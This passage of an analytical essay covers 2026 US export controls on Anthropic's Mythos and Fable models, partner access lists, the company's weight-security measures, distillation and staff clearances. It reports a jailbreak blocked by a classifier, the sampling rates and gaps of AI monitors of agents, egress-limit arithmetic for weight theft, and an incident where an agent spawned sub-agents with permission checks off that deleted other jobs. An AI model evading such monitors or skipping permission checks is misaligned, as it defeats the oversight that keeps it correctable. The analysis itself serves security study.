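On June 26, Lutnick dropped the license requirement for Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to the organizations listed in an annex to his letter, to their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that he had considered the risk of diversion and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He didn't mention Fable. Read literally, this let Anthropic's foreign engineers use Mythos 5 without a license, though they still needed one for Fable,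 which had more safeguards.

The department ended the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

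Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would tell officials promptly about significant jailbreaks, assign staff and computing power to joint research, and work toward a voluntary industry-wide standard. It began drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Scores would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. If Anthropic's account of Amazon's technique is accurate, the technique would score low on at least the first of these criteria.

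The dispute began over a rule about who could use Fable, but the published settlement did not require Anthropic to check anyone's nationality. The dispute ended with a better filter on what users could ask Fable.

### Letting in named partners

Project Glasswing instead limits access to organizations that Anthropic admits one at a time. It began in April 2026, when the company shared the first Mythos model with a limited group so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers found them. By early June, about 200 firms had access, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft.

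Anthropic chose the partners, but the government had a growing influence on the choice. Kim (2026), in *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*, relays a Washington Post report that several weeks before the order, the company had given the administration a list of 111 organizations to review. Around the beginning of June, Anthropic added roughly 150 organizations, including SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier. Tom's Hardware reports that shortly afterward the White House asked Anthropic to remove the carrier, and that the company did so immediately.

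SK Telecom itself did little business in China, with seven employees there and about $1.9 million in revenue in 2024. Officials were concerned about its parent, SK Group, whose affiliates have large Chinese interests in fields including semiconductors. The US government similarly looks at who owns a contractor before giving it access to classified information. Anthropic either hadn't looked at SK Group or hadn't thought it mattered.

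The carrier's access was authorized until Anthropic withdrew it, so this was a dispute over who should have access rather than a break-in. If a group linked to China did use Mythos, as claimed, that would be unauthorized access, but the claim rests on the single source that Hoefer mentions. An organization that fears infiltration would want to know much more about how partners guard their accounts.

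With the letter of June 26, the Commerce Secretary began deciding which partners could use Mythos. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that he cleared more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic described them as organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Press accounts of the letter mention no criteria for selection and no appeal procedure. Foreign governments and companies had to wait, and European officials complained about depending on decisions in Washington. The Commerce Department's legal control over Mythos ended four days later, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government about which other partners to readmit, in the US and abroad.

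Also on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, at the government's request but without a formal order. Bloomberg describes these partners as approved by the government. OpenAI's wording, quoted by Mondaq, is that their participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean only that officials saw the names. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step toward wider release, and Axios reports that the company considered the government's reviews unsustainable.

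OpenAI's nearest equivalent to Glasswing is a program called Daybreak. When the company announced GPT-6 Astra in September, it said it planned to use Daybreak to expand access and offer less restrictive safeguards for cybersecurity work. The version on general sale refuses advanced hacking requests. Both companies sell a filtered model to the public and reserve fuller abilities for selected users.

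### Rules that nobody outside has read

The legal background to these lists is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2. It set up the voluntary 30-day review of new models. Axios credits Sacks with keeping a licensing system out of the order, which he thought would favor the largest developers. Ten days after the signing, however, one of those developers needed a license. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", because no company would now defy the White House.

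Agencies had until August to set up a formal process for assessing models. That month, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration and companies were working out secret safety measures together, and that lawmakers had attacked the strategy as "ad-hoc". Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

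There may be good reasons to keep some of it secret. A test that shows exactly which hacking tasks worry the government would also show attackers where to look. But the criteria for admitting partners seem less sensitive. The rules for handling classified information are public, including how often inventories must be taken. A hospital that wants to use Mythos has no comparable document, so it can't tell whether it would qualify or what it would have to change.

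In the autumn, Anthropic was still worried that the government might single it out. Rahman's *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* reports that Anthropic's stock market filing listed licensing restrictions and visa actions against its staff among the ways this could happen. The company kept the two-tier arrangement for the September and November versions of Fable and Mythos.

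### Need to know for users

The June order and the partner lists both restrict use without moving the weights, but one resembles a need-to-know rule much more closely than the other.

| | Clearance and need to know | Order of June 12 | Mythos list of June 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets a decision | Each person | Everyone at once, unless Commerce grants a license | Each organization |
| What officials look at | Background and eligibility | Citizenship or permanent residence | Risk of diversion, by unpublished criteria |
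| Purpose of access | A specific government task | Any | Mainly defending critical infrastructure |
| People or bodies admitted | As few as the work allows | US citizens and permanent residents, in principle | More than 100 institutions |

The June order is the weaker match to classified handling. A US clearance usually requires citizenship, but an investigator then investigates the person, and someone else decides whether the job requires the information. The order left out both steps. It would have given access to an American with no use for the model and denied it to the Canadian engineer who was repairing its safeguards. Lutnick's letter also didn't identify any damage, which an official must be able to do when classifying a document.

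The partner list ties access to a purpose, which is the most important part of need to know. A company that runs a power grid, for example, has an obvious reason to look for flaws in the software that controls the grid. The government can check an organization's ownership and business without investigating each employee, and the exemption for foreign employees shows that Lutnick was willing to let employers he trusted choose the individuals. Checking organizations instead of individuals makes the list manageable but looser than a compartment. If each of 200 partners gave the model to 50 people, which is a guess, 10,000 people would have it, possibly without any background checks. About as many people could use the isolated GPT-4 that Microsoft built for US agencies in 2024.

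Moussouris' remarks about Amazon's report point to the main drawback of a short list of vetted partners. Defenders everywhere need to ask a model the questions that Amazon's researchers asked, and most of them work for organizations that officials in Washington don't know. A small water utility may need the help more than the largest software companies, which already have good security teams, but it is less likely to be invited.

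One advantage of controlling use rather than documents is that the developer can cut off access. Anthropic cut off every customer's access to Fable within five hours of receiving the letter, and it cut off SK Telecom as soon as the White House asked. Anthropic can't take back answers it has already given, including any descriptions of software flaws, just as an agency that revokes a clearance can't make the person forget what he has read. But a former user can't get new answers.

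That advantage lasts only while the developer has the sole copies of the weights, and neither the June order nor the partner lists made the weights harder to steal.

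## How a company guards weights that are in service

Protecting a commercial model's weights from theft is mostly the developer's job. Anthropic activated a set of measures it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Some restrict use, mainly through filters that block help with biological weapons. The rest protect the weights, since anyone who stole them could run the model without the filters. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes both kinds, including more than 100 new security controls.

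Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution because the model had done clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to weapons. The company hadn't established that Opus 4 needed this much protection, and it reserved the right to drop ASL-3 later. By February 2026, Anthropic was requiring ASL-3 for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 but not for the smaller Haiku 4.5. As with classified documents, the level of protection depends on how much harm a loss could cause, but here the company that owns the weights judges that harm itself.

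### Access to the file

An Anthropic employee who needs the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person to approve the request when it is made. The permission expires automatically. In October 2024, Anthropic described its aim as removing persistent, high-privilege access to the weights (Anthropic, 2026), and it planned research tools that would let people work without accessing the file. The approval rule is a software version of the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, so an attacker who takes over one employee's account still needs a colleague's approval.

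The rule works only if the colleague thinks before approving. In a related case, Anthropic's staff often have to approve commands before Claude runs them on their computers, and Anthropic found this review weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant. This is probably because almost every command is harmless, so people stop being careful. Requests for the weights are presumably rarer and get more attention, but most of them are harmless too.

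Anthropic also lets employees' devices run only programs it has approved in advance, a practice known as binary allowlisting. If an engineer opens a malicious attachment, the program inside it shouldn't start. According to Anthropic, the allowlist and the company's detection software together block less sophisticated malware. An attack that works through an approved program could still succeed.

Some changes to the code around the weights need extra reviews. Engineers must sign their changes cryptographically, and designated teams own the critical parts. Claude helps review routine changes so the work doesn't slow down much. In a government cloud, a senior official accepts the risk of a new service before anyone can use it. Anthropic leaves most such decisions to colleagues in the course of their work, which suits a service whose software can change several times a week.

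Other controls provide some of the protection of a guarded room. Only devices that Anthropic manages and has explicitly approved can sign in to systems containing the weights. Privileged users of its cloud accounts have to sign in again every hour. The systems reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, so a thief can't use a stolen password from his own computer. Another rule stops anyone from writing the weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter.

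Most copies are on other companies' machines, and Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including audit logs and protection against insiders. This requirement resembles the government's rule that each copy of a secret gets the same protection as the original, but meeting it is harder. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's 186-page document on ai.rud.is, relays Anthropic's warning that new computing capacity keeps arriving from providers whose security is uneven.

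### Monitoring people and agents

Anthropic collects security logs centrally and uses software that raises alerts about unusual activity. It also sets up honeypots, which are decoys that no honest employee has a reason to open. Its 2024 plan included fake model weights as decoys. In May 2025, about one in twenty employees worked on security or something close to it, just above the minimum in the company's own standard.

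AI agents do a growing share of the monitoring. In February 2026, a supervising model checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude produced for more than 90% of employees. It raised about 10,000 flags a week, and after further filtering a researcher read summaries and about 20 full transcripts. In a pilot test, it caught 91% of 187 subtle attacks Anthropic had staged. That is a good result, but the model can't catch attacks in actions outside the sample.

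ai.rud.is reports that by the summer, one monitor was checking 25% of the consequential actions of the most common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models used tools. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models all happened in the traffic checked at the 0.2% rate. A staff member of the testing organization METR spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

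One accident happened close to what ASL-3 is supposed to protect. An employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started more agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic learned of the agents from the deletion, not from its monitoring. The company thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

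Nothing suggests that the agent tried to copy weights. But the accident showed a serious weakness in the record-keeping, because a classified system depends on knowing afterward who did what. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping their permission checks. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, its post from the end of August, reports that the company also extended its monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents.

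Outsiders can't judge how strong this security is. Both of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports list ten main controls for the weights, and in the August report the company removed its caveats on six of them without saying which six. A list of weaknesses would help attackers, which is a decent reason for withholding the details and the same one governments give.

### Which attackers the measures should stop

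Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security to protect against activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, and state-backed hackers who attack many targets at once with ordinary techniques. The design did not cover states that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten private groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from unknown software flaws.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers "basic" insiders, defined as people without access to the systems that process weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access. The two-person rule applies to sophisticated insiders and probably makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its measures would stop them.

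Until May 14, 2025, the policy explicitly left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That day Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, and later that month it activated ASL-3. The company called the change minor, which is hard to agree with, because governments invented clearances and compartments to deal with employees who have access to secrets.

The definition also leaves unclear which cloud company employees have access to the weights. Few do if access means permission to open them. If it means being able to reach the machines physically or through the network, many more people count as sophisticated insiders, whom the measures were never meant to stop. Confidential computing might keep some of them away from the weights.

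Anthropic's reason for excluding states has changed. In 2025 the company expected further tests to confirm that the model wouldn't add much to what a state could already do. In February 2026 it wrote that defending against state attackers would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". According to ai.rud.is, by August it was saying that no frontier developer could yet withstand them. The newer explanation is more convincing. It is also more worrying, because it would hold even for a model that a state badly wanted.

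Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends stronger security for the industry than the company itself commits to. It calls for security roughly in line with RAND's Security Level 4, the second-highest, once models can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons or can automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 but won't commit to meeting the recommended level unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers stopped to improve their security, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

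Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, which call for stronger safeguards as models become more capable. OpenAI said in June 2025 that it protected its weights with access controls, hardened infrastructure, egress controls and monitoring. Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's security levels and recommends higher ones for more dangerous capabilities. The three companies use much the same types of control. DeepMind's targets are easier to compare with an outside standard because they use RAND's levels, but Anthropic gives more detail about the controls and names the attackers it doesn't expect to stop.

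### The arithmetic of an egress limit

Most of Anthropic's measures would be familiar to a bank. Anthropic considers its egress limit, which restricts the bandwidth for data leaving its systems, more unusual. A slower connection gives the security team more time to notice that a very large file is leaving. The SL5 standard also includes bandwidth limits.

Anthropic called its limits on outbound bandwidth preliminary in 2025 and hasn't given the rates, so the figures here are assumptions. If the weights take up one terabyte, stealing them would take about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second and about 93 days at one megabit per second. At the slower rate, someone would have three months to notice the traffic, and Anthropic would probably have released three or four newer models before the transfer finished.

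But the model also has to answer customers. If it writes a million answers at once, each at 50 tokens a second and 4 bytes a token, the service sends out 200 megabytes a second. At that rate, its ordinary answers add up to the size of the whole weights file every 83 minutes.

A cap on total traffic therefore can't protect the weights, because any cap high enough to serve the customers is also high enough for a thief who can use all of it. Each machine and channel needs its own limit, set to fit its work. If each running copy of the model handles 200 answers at a time, the million answers need 5,000 copies.

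| Channel, with assumed figures | Data sent per second | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Connection at one gigabit per second | 125 megabytes | 2.2 hours |
| Connection at one megabit per second | 125 kilobytes | 93 days |
| Whole service, one million answers at once | 200 megabytes | 83 minutes |
| One copy of the model, 200 answers at once | 40 kilobytes | 289 days |
| One answer | 200 bytes | 158 years |

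A thief who controls the machines running one copy of the model would need most of a year to get the file out at the permitted rate. Machines used for storage and administration don't serve customers, so their limit on traffic to the public internet can be close to zero. This limit matters because the storage machines hold the weights in one piece.

Separate limits on each machine fail if someone controls many machines at once. A thief who controls all 5,000 copies can again send out the weights in 83 minutes. The security team therefore also has to add up the traffic across machines and compare the total with what customers asked for. Research on compressing models weakens all such limits, because a smaller file takes less time to send.

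The developer's own deliveries need an exception to the speed limit, because a complete copy of each new release has to reach every data center that will serve it. At one megabit per second, the model would be out of date by the time it arrived. On these links the developer instead has to control where the file can go, which is the purpose of Anthropic's rule about storage outside its perimeter.

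Limiting how much data leaves also doesn't establish that the data is really an answer. According to Anthropic's safety roadmap (2026), last updated in October, the company has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. If it works well, data that a thief had slipped in among the answers should fail the check, since the model wouldn't have produced it. Anthropic also attaches digital signatures to all the tokens that move between its internal systems, so that a machine can detect changes made along the way. The signatures have so far caught one fault, which was harmless and extremely rare.

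This is the closest thing yet to the checkpoint that a classified model serving the public would need, with software instead of a reviewer examining what goes out. But it is a prototype, and one harmless fault does not show how well it would withstand a skilled attacker who had studied it.

Anthropic has changed its position on stricter isolation. In 2025 it thought the weights might eventually have to move to air-gapped networks, and saw egress limits as a step toward that. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments, mostly to find out how much productivity its staff would lose in them, and planned to run some inference in isolated environments soon. It had put less effort into the prototypes' physical security. Physical security is now among its goals for July 2027, as it builds more of its own data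 centers.

### Copying a model from its answers

None of these controls stops distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on Claude's answers. The two-person rule doesn't apply, because distillation doesn't require access to the weights.

In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed three large campaigns of this kind by foreign AI developers. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* (2026) puts the total at more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 deceptive accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a single account needn't have looked suspicious.

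The campaigns probably took very little data compared with the size of the weights. If Claude wrote 1,000 tokens in each exchange, again at 4 bytes a token, the three campaigns together took about 64 gigabytes. The hypothetical service with a million simultaneous answers sends that much in a little over five minutes. Any bandwidth limit strict enough to catch the campaigns would also have cut off paying customers.

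How much capability a rival gains this way is harder to say. Anthropic tested it by training base models, which have had only the first stage of training, on transcripts of real use with and without its defenses against copying. According to ai.rud.is, the models gained clearly less in programming and hacking with the defenses on, while the results for biology were mixed. The transcripts without defenses must therefore have passed on some real ability in those first two fields. This is far from showing that distillation recovers most of a frontier model's capability, though a rival with a better base model or many more transcripts might get better results than Anthropic did.

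Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the resulting model improves on tests of programming, hacking or biology. The three campaigns collected about 16 million exchanges. One transcript can contain many exchanges, but the campaigns were almost certainly large enough to reach the transcript threshold.

The defenses work by hiding how the model reached its answer, because a rival learns more from the intermediate steps than from the result alone. Since Opus 4, Claude's customers have by default seen a summary of its reasoning. With Fable 5, Anthropic also began to change the remarks the model makes between actions, such as opening a file and running a program. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, replaces remarks of 50 to 500 tokens with shorter paraphrases.

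Customers also see less of what the model is doing on their behalf, and the protection is limited. A fault weakened the paraphrasing on one service for a few days after Fable 5's launch, and Anthropic described the defenses as "not yet highly robust" against people deliberately trying to get around them.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) mentions one case of illicit distillation involving one of the newest models, in the Fable or Mythos class. The report covers only a selection of notable cases, so there may have been other attempts.

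Distilled copies create a safety problem as well as a commercial one. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, they are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Anthropic loses sales to such copies, so it has an interest in making them sound dangerous, but the claim is plausible because training on Claude's answers doesn't copy the filters that run around it, and a rival who wants a model to refuse dangerous requests has to train it to do so.

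### Thefts on the public record

Few losses of weights are publicly known, and the best-known ones look more like leaks than break-ins. In the two cases RAND pointed to, the developer had already given out copies. Meta had given its 2023 model to approved researchers before it appeared online, and the French company Mistral had given its model to a customer, whose employee leaked it in 2024. Stronger defenses around the developers' own machines wouldn't have helped in either case.

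The public record is a poor guide to how often weights are stolen. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never find out. Leaks become known because the leaker posts the model publicly, whereas an intelligence service would want to keep its theft secret. A company that discovered such a theft might also have commercial or legal reasons not to disclose it.

In an April 2026 incident, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic gained access to a restricted model without stealing anything that ASL-3 protects. They used a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The key gave them access to several models, including the first Mythos, for about two weeks. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of discovering it. Anthropic said that nobody had accessed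 the weights or customers' data.

The contractors could use Mythos but never had its weights, and Anthropic could end their access by disabling a key. This is fairly good evidence for separating access to a model from access to its weights, though it comes from Anthropic's own account, and contractors who come across a key are much weaker opponents than a foreign intelligence service.

A longer failure involved the same vendors. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters for biological weapons were off for all traffic from people whom vendors had hired to rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the vendors, had about 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. The weights were as secure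 as before, but people could use the models without these filters, which is one of the main things that protecting weights is meant to prevent.

Anthropic expects attempts to steal its weights to become more likely. As it checks customers more strictly, keeps more of their data and hinders distillation, an unfiltered model becomes harder to get through ordinary access. This makes stealing the weights comparatively more attractive, especially to the states that ASL-3 isn't designed to stop.

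## Clearing and compartmenting the engineers

Anthropic doesn't claim that its ASL-3 measures would stop an employee with lasting access to the systems that hold the weights. Governments rely on security clearances and need-to-know rules to guard against such employees. An AI developer could put its engineers through the government's clearance system or build a private version.

### The size and speed of the clearance system

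About 5.4 million people in the US system were eligible for access to classified information or for a sensitive position in October 2022, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), and about five million of them worked for the Pentagon or its contractors. ClearanceJobs, a trade news site, reports that the Pentagon's own total had reached roughly 5.5 million by early fiscal 2026. But in recent years only 2.2 to 2.4 million of these people have held jobs that gave them access to secrets. People lose that access when they leave the job but stay eligible for some time afterward.

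An AI developer's staff would add few people to those already being vetted. About 984,000 contractor personnel are enrolled in continuous vetting, an ongoing automated check of public and government records, while Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts about 95% of federal background investigations, stopped offering periodic reinvestigations in June 2026, with a few exceptions, and now relies on continuous vetting. The six-year and ten-year reinvestigations in the Pentagon's cloud contract date from the older system.

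The waiting time is a bigger obstacle. ClearanceJobs reports DCSA's latest averages for contractors' employees who apply for the first time:

| Stage | Secret, days | Top Secret, days |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Decision | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

The decision now takes longer than the investigation at both levels. DCSA told the National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC), where officials meet contractors, in March 2026 that this was partly because investigators had finished many old cases and passed them on all at once. That left a backlog of about 12,000 for the officials who decide, according to the committee's minutes (NISPPAC, 2026).

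DCSA gives averages, not medians, and a few very slow cases can raise an average a lot. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), federal investigations for high-risk positions, which include Top Secret ones, averaged 67 days for the fastest 90% and 82 days for all cases in the spring quarter, so the slowest tenth must have averaged about 217 days. A typical applicant for a Top Secret clearance probably waits less than 243 days, and a slow case probably takes much longer.

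It is hard to tell whether clearances are taking longer. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret at the end of 2025, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. Older figures are less reliable. GAO found that 86% of the timeliness data it analyzed were inaccurate, a third by at least 20%, and that agencies often understated the wait in what they reported from 2020 to 2024. Officials said they had corrected the method from fiscal 2025 onward.

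Many federal workers start work before their investigation ends. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates, from incomplete data, that about 80% of people undergoing vetting can begin work on a preliminary determination, which relies on clean forms, fingerprints and quick record checks. For high-risk positions, this determination took about 24 days in the spring. It doesn't by itself give access to classified information, but an interim clearance, also based on early checks, does so while the investigation continues.

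Interim access makes sense when an employee will learn secrets gradually over several years, but it makes less sense for model weights, because a dishonest engineer has to copy the file only once.

### Before the first application

A company needs a facility clearance before it can submit its engineers' forms. To get one, it needs a sponsor with classified work for it to do, and officials examine whether foreigners own, control or influence it. The form for this review includes a question about any agreements with foreign persons. Contractors told NISPPAC that answering it takes months of internal coordination, even for commercial arrangements that have nothing to do with security. A defense contractor may have a few hundred such agreements, but a developer that sells subscriptions around the world could have millions if officials counted each subscription as an agreement.

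The engineers would also need a secure facility to work in, and contractors say accrediting one takes 12 to 18 months. If a developer applied for the accreditation and the clearances on the same day, the average engineer would be cleared at least four months before the facility was ready. Since January 2026, contractors have been able to approve their own open storage areas under DCSA's procedures, which should help with less sensitive material.

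### Citizenship

Only US citizens can get a clearance, and contractors have to check proof of citizenship. Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, allows a narrow exception. An agency with compelling reasons may give a foreign national with special expertise limited access for a specific program. That access can't exceed the level the government could release to the person's own country, and investigators must be able to cover the past ten years of the person's life. A lab might use this exception for one irreplaceable scientist, but it would be a poor way to staff a research department.

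Naturalized Americans can get clearances on the same terms as people born in the country, so the share of a developer's researchers who are foreign-born overstates the share who would be ineligible. Permanent residents are ineligible, although a green card was enough under the Commerce Department's letter of June 2026.

The evidence on how many engineers this would exclude is indirect. The June order affected enough of Anthropic's employees to cause days of confusion inside the company, and Anthropic's stock market filing later listed visa actions against its staff as a risk. Both suggest that the company depends heavily on foreign nationals, but neither includes a number.

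### A thousand engineers

Suppose a developer wants Top Secret clearances for 1,000 engineers, and assume 30% of them are not US citizens. The 700 citizens apply on January 1 and wait the average 243 days, until about the end of August. According to the official in charge of contractors' appeals, 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favorably, so about 686 of the 700 would get a clearance.

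| Assumed share of non-citizens | Applicants | Cleared | Left without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 882 | 118 |
| 30% | 700 | 686 | 314 |
| 50% | 500 | 490 | 510 |

In the middle case, the citizenship rule removes about 21 times as many engineers as the investigators do. The 98% approval rate may be too high for AI researchers, since many have relatives abroad, and it excludes people who never apply because they expect a refusal. But citizenship would be the larger barrier even if investigators refused one applicant in ten.

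At its recent pace, Anthropic would release nine or ten more models before the 686 engineers had their clearances. The engineers could do other work in the meantime, but together they would spend more than 450 years waiting to start the work that required clearance.

New hires would keep joining the queue. If Anthropic's new hires needed clearances at the same rate as its current staff, of whom 1,000 would need them, about 38 new hires a month would need one, and 26 of those would be eligible. With an eight-month wait, about 210 eligible new engineers would be in the queue at any time.

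The government could handle another 700 cases. DCSA had more than 152,000 pending in the spring quarter, up from 98,000 in January, so these would add less than half a percent. Most of the burden would fall on the developer, which would have to replace or reassign the people who couldn't be cleared.

### Vetting by the company

A developer that wants some of these protections without waiting for the government could vet its own staff. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. It is the first draft from the task force that Thiergart co-leads. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the wider project, but they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

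A person's level depends on how close the job comes to the most sensitive models and their infrastructure. At SenL-1, the company runs baseline checks, monitors the employee periodically, and requires an ordinary nondisclosure agreement. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, it interviews the person and their references and verifies what they say. At the strictest levels, it also closely monitors the person's activity on compartmented systems and imposes special rules on people with custody of the secrets, including restrictions that continue after they leave the company.

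Critical operations on a protected model require two authorized people, as they do at Anthropic. Only someone at SenL-5 can enter unescorted the areas where people or machines handle protected information, and a second person must still be there. The company's chief security officer or a site security manager, rather than a government official, accredits the facility.

Companies could probably set up such a system sooner than they could get government clearances for everyone. The government's citizenship rule also doesn't apply to a private vetting program, so a developer could keep a foreign engineer it had trusted for years, as far as export and employment law allow.

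Thiergart and colleagues call their five levels the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but they doubt that it is strong enough. The first open question they list is whether private vetting can suffice. They mention classified contracts, information sharing and new legal authority as ways to involve the government. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 moved toward such involvement by telling agencies to help willing AI companies protect their models.

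Their doubt seems justified. A company can interview a candidate's former colleagues, but it can't search an intelligence agency's files for his name or find out that a consultant who pays him for advice works for a foreign intelligence service. The attacker they have in mind could have a budget of up to $1 billion and several years to spend it, so it could offer a single engineer $10 million with 1% of its budget.

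Government vetting does not guarantee security either. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports that DCSA documented more than 800 security violations at cleared contractors' facilities in fiscal 2025. Many may have resulted from carelessness rather than disloyalty, but carelessness is also a common way to lose information. The strongest argument for involving the government is its access to intelligence about the people who might recruit an employee, which a company cannot replace with interviews.

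### What the engineers know

The weights are a file, and the developer can list the machines that hold it. The engineers' knowledge of how to make the next model is much harder to confine.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on weights to this knowledge. It defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems materially better. One example would be a way of ordering the training text so that a model learns faster.

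Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival two years behind who obtained all the missing methods could train an equally good model with an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need. Stolen methods would also help a thief build the next few models, whereas stolen weights provide only one, which the developer will soon replace.

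An engineer's new training trick might exist as code on a laptop, a paragraph in a design document, several chat messages and a slide from a meeting, and everyone at the meeting could remember it. If one of those people takes a job elsewhere, the AI developer can take back their laptop, but they will still know how the trick works.

RAND identified 44 ways insights can leak. Some involve hacking, but the experts it consulted also considered spying through people and exploiting weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures highly feasible for attackers at every skill level. Insights can also leak without an attacker. For example, a researcher may reveal too much while answering an interesting question after a conference talk.

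The team sets out five insight security levels, each meant to withstand a more capable attacker than the one before. The lowest two are mostly ordinary good practice. Level 3 adds formal classification of data, a program against insider threats, separated networks and checks on suppliers. The team thinks an organization could manage these and still be recognizable as a company. Levels 4 and 5 require isolated compartmented facilities shielded against electronic eavesdropping, vetting to government standards, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

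A company that takes these measures still needs to protect its weights, because the weights reveal some of the methods behind them. It can protect its weights and its insights at different levels. In the RAND team's example, it might choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights.

### The recorder in the conference room

In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee, a 35-year-old Saudi national, on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in a San Francisco meeting room used by the company's executives. Asianet Newsable, citing the Justice Department, reports that the recorder was wrapped in toilet paper and drew power from a USB port behind a television. The criminal complaint alleges that people used the room to discuss proprietary research, product plans and dealings with governments. No court has yet tested these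 allegations.

Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, said the case showed how far people would go to overtake the United States in AI. He said that commercial and state-sponsored espionage both occur, but he did not call this case state-sponsored.

The reported allegations concern conversations, which the usual defenses for weights would not have protected. An hour of conversation is about 9,000 words, or some 50 kilobytes of text. A two-terabyte weights file is about 40 million times larger. A limit on outbound data that would delay the theft of the file for months would let the transcript through in less than a second, and someone could carry a recorder out of the building without using the network at all.

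SCIF rules, which keep electronic devices outside, fit this kind of threat much better. A developer could equip a few meeting rooms this way without changing how it handles weights. It would also have to keep the discussion in those rooms, which is harder because researchers talk about their work in other places, such as at lunch.

Compartments would have helped less in this room. Executives need to know about research, products and government work to run the company, so their meetings cover information that compartments are meant to separate.

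A single accusation is very weak evidence about the reliability of foreign employees in general, and an American could have hidden the same device. The case could still be used to argue for the citizenship rule, since a Saudi national couldn't have had an ordinary clearance, but the rule would also remove several hundred other engineers in the example of 1,000.

### Who has to read the weights

Thiergart and colleagues list four activities whose systems need direct access to the weights: training, inference, fine-tuning, and mechanistic interpretability, which studies what the numbers inside a model represent. The people who use these systems don't necessarily need to open the weights file. For example, a researcher can submit a training program to run on the protected machines and get back a graph of the errors.

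How far this can go and how much a person knows about the developer's methods both depend on the job. The ratings here are rough judgments.

| Job | Contact with the weights | Knowledge of methods |
|---|---|---|
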